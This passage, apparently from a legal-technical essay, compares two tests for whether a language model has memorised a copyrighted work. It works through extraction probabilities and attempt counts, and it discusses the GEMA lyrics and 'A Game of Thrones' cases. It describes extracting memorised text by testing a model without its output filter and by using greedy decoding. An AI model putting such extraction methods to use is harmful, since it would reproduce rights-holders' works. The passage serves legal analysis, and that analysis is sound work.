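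The two approaches require different measurements. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's approach, an expert would test the model without its output filter, preferably with access to token probabilities, and could use any prompt that does not supply the text. The expert would compare the probability of the work with that of matched controls to show that the model had stored the wording. The number of attempts needed to extract the text would not matter much.

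Under Lemley and Cooper's approach, the effort needed to extract a passage becomes the main measurement. The expert would have to report the prompts, settings, number of attempts and cost. If a model produces a passage with probability p, extracting it takes 1/p attempts on average.

Suppose a model has memorised two passages of 200 tokens each, or about 150 words:

| Probability per token | Probability of the whole passage | Average attempts needed |
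|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 7 to 8 |
| 0.90 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 billion |

Both passages in the table are far more probable than an unfamiliar passage with a probability of 0.1 per token, which would have a total probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Cooper and Grimmelmann would presumably say that the model contains both, but it seems to contain only the first by Lemley and Cooper's test.

But the model will produce the whole second passage on the first attempt if it is set to always choose the most probable token, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one. Software developers can often choose this setting, but chatbot users usually can't. A court applying the test would therefore have to decide whether to assume a developer's access or a chatbot user's, and whether to test the model alone or the product with its filters.

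The complete lyrics in the GEMA case satisfy both approaches, because simple prompts to the public chatbot produced them. The 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones* are a harder case. They show that the model memorised the passage, but the figure of 5.3 million prompts does not show how hard it was to extract, because the expert used those prompts on many books. To measure the difficulty, the expert would have to report how often the successful prompt works when repeated.
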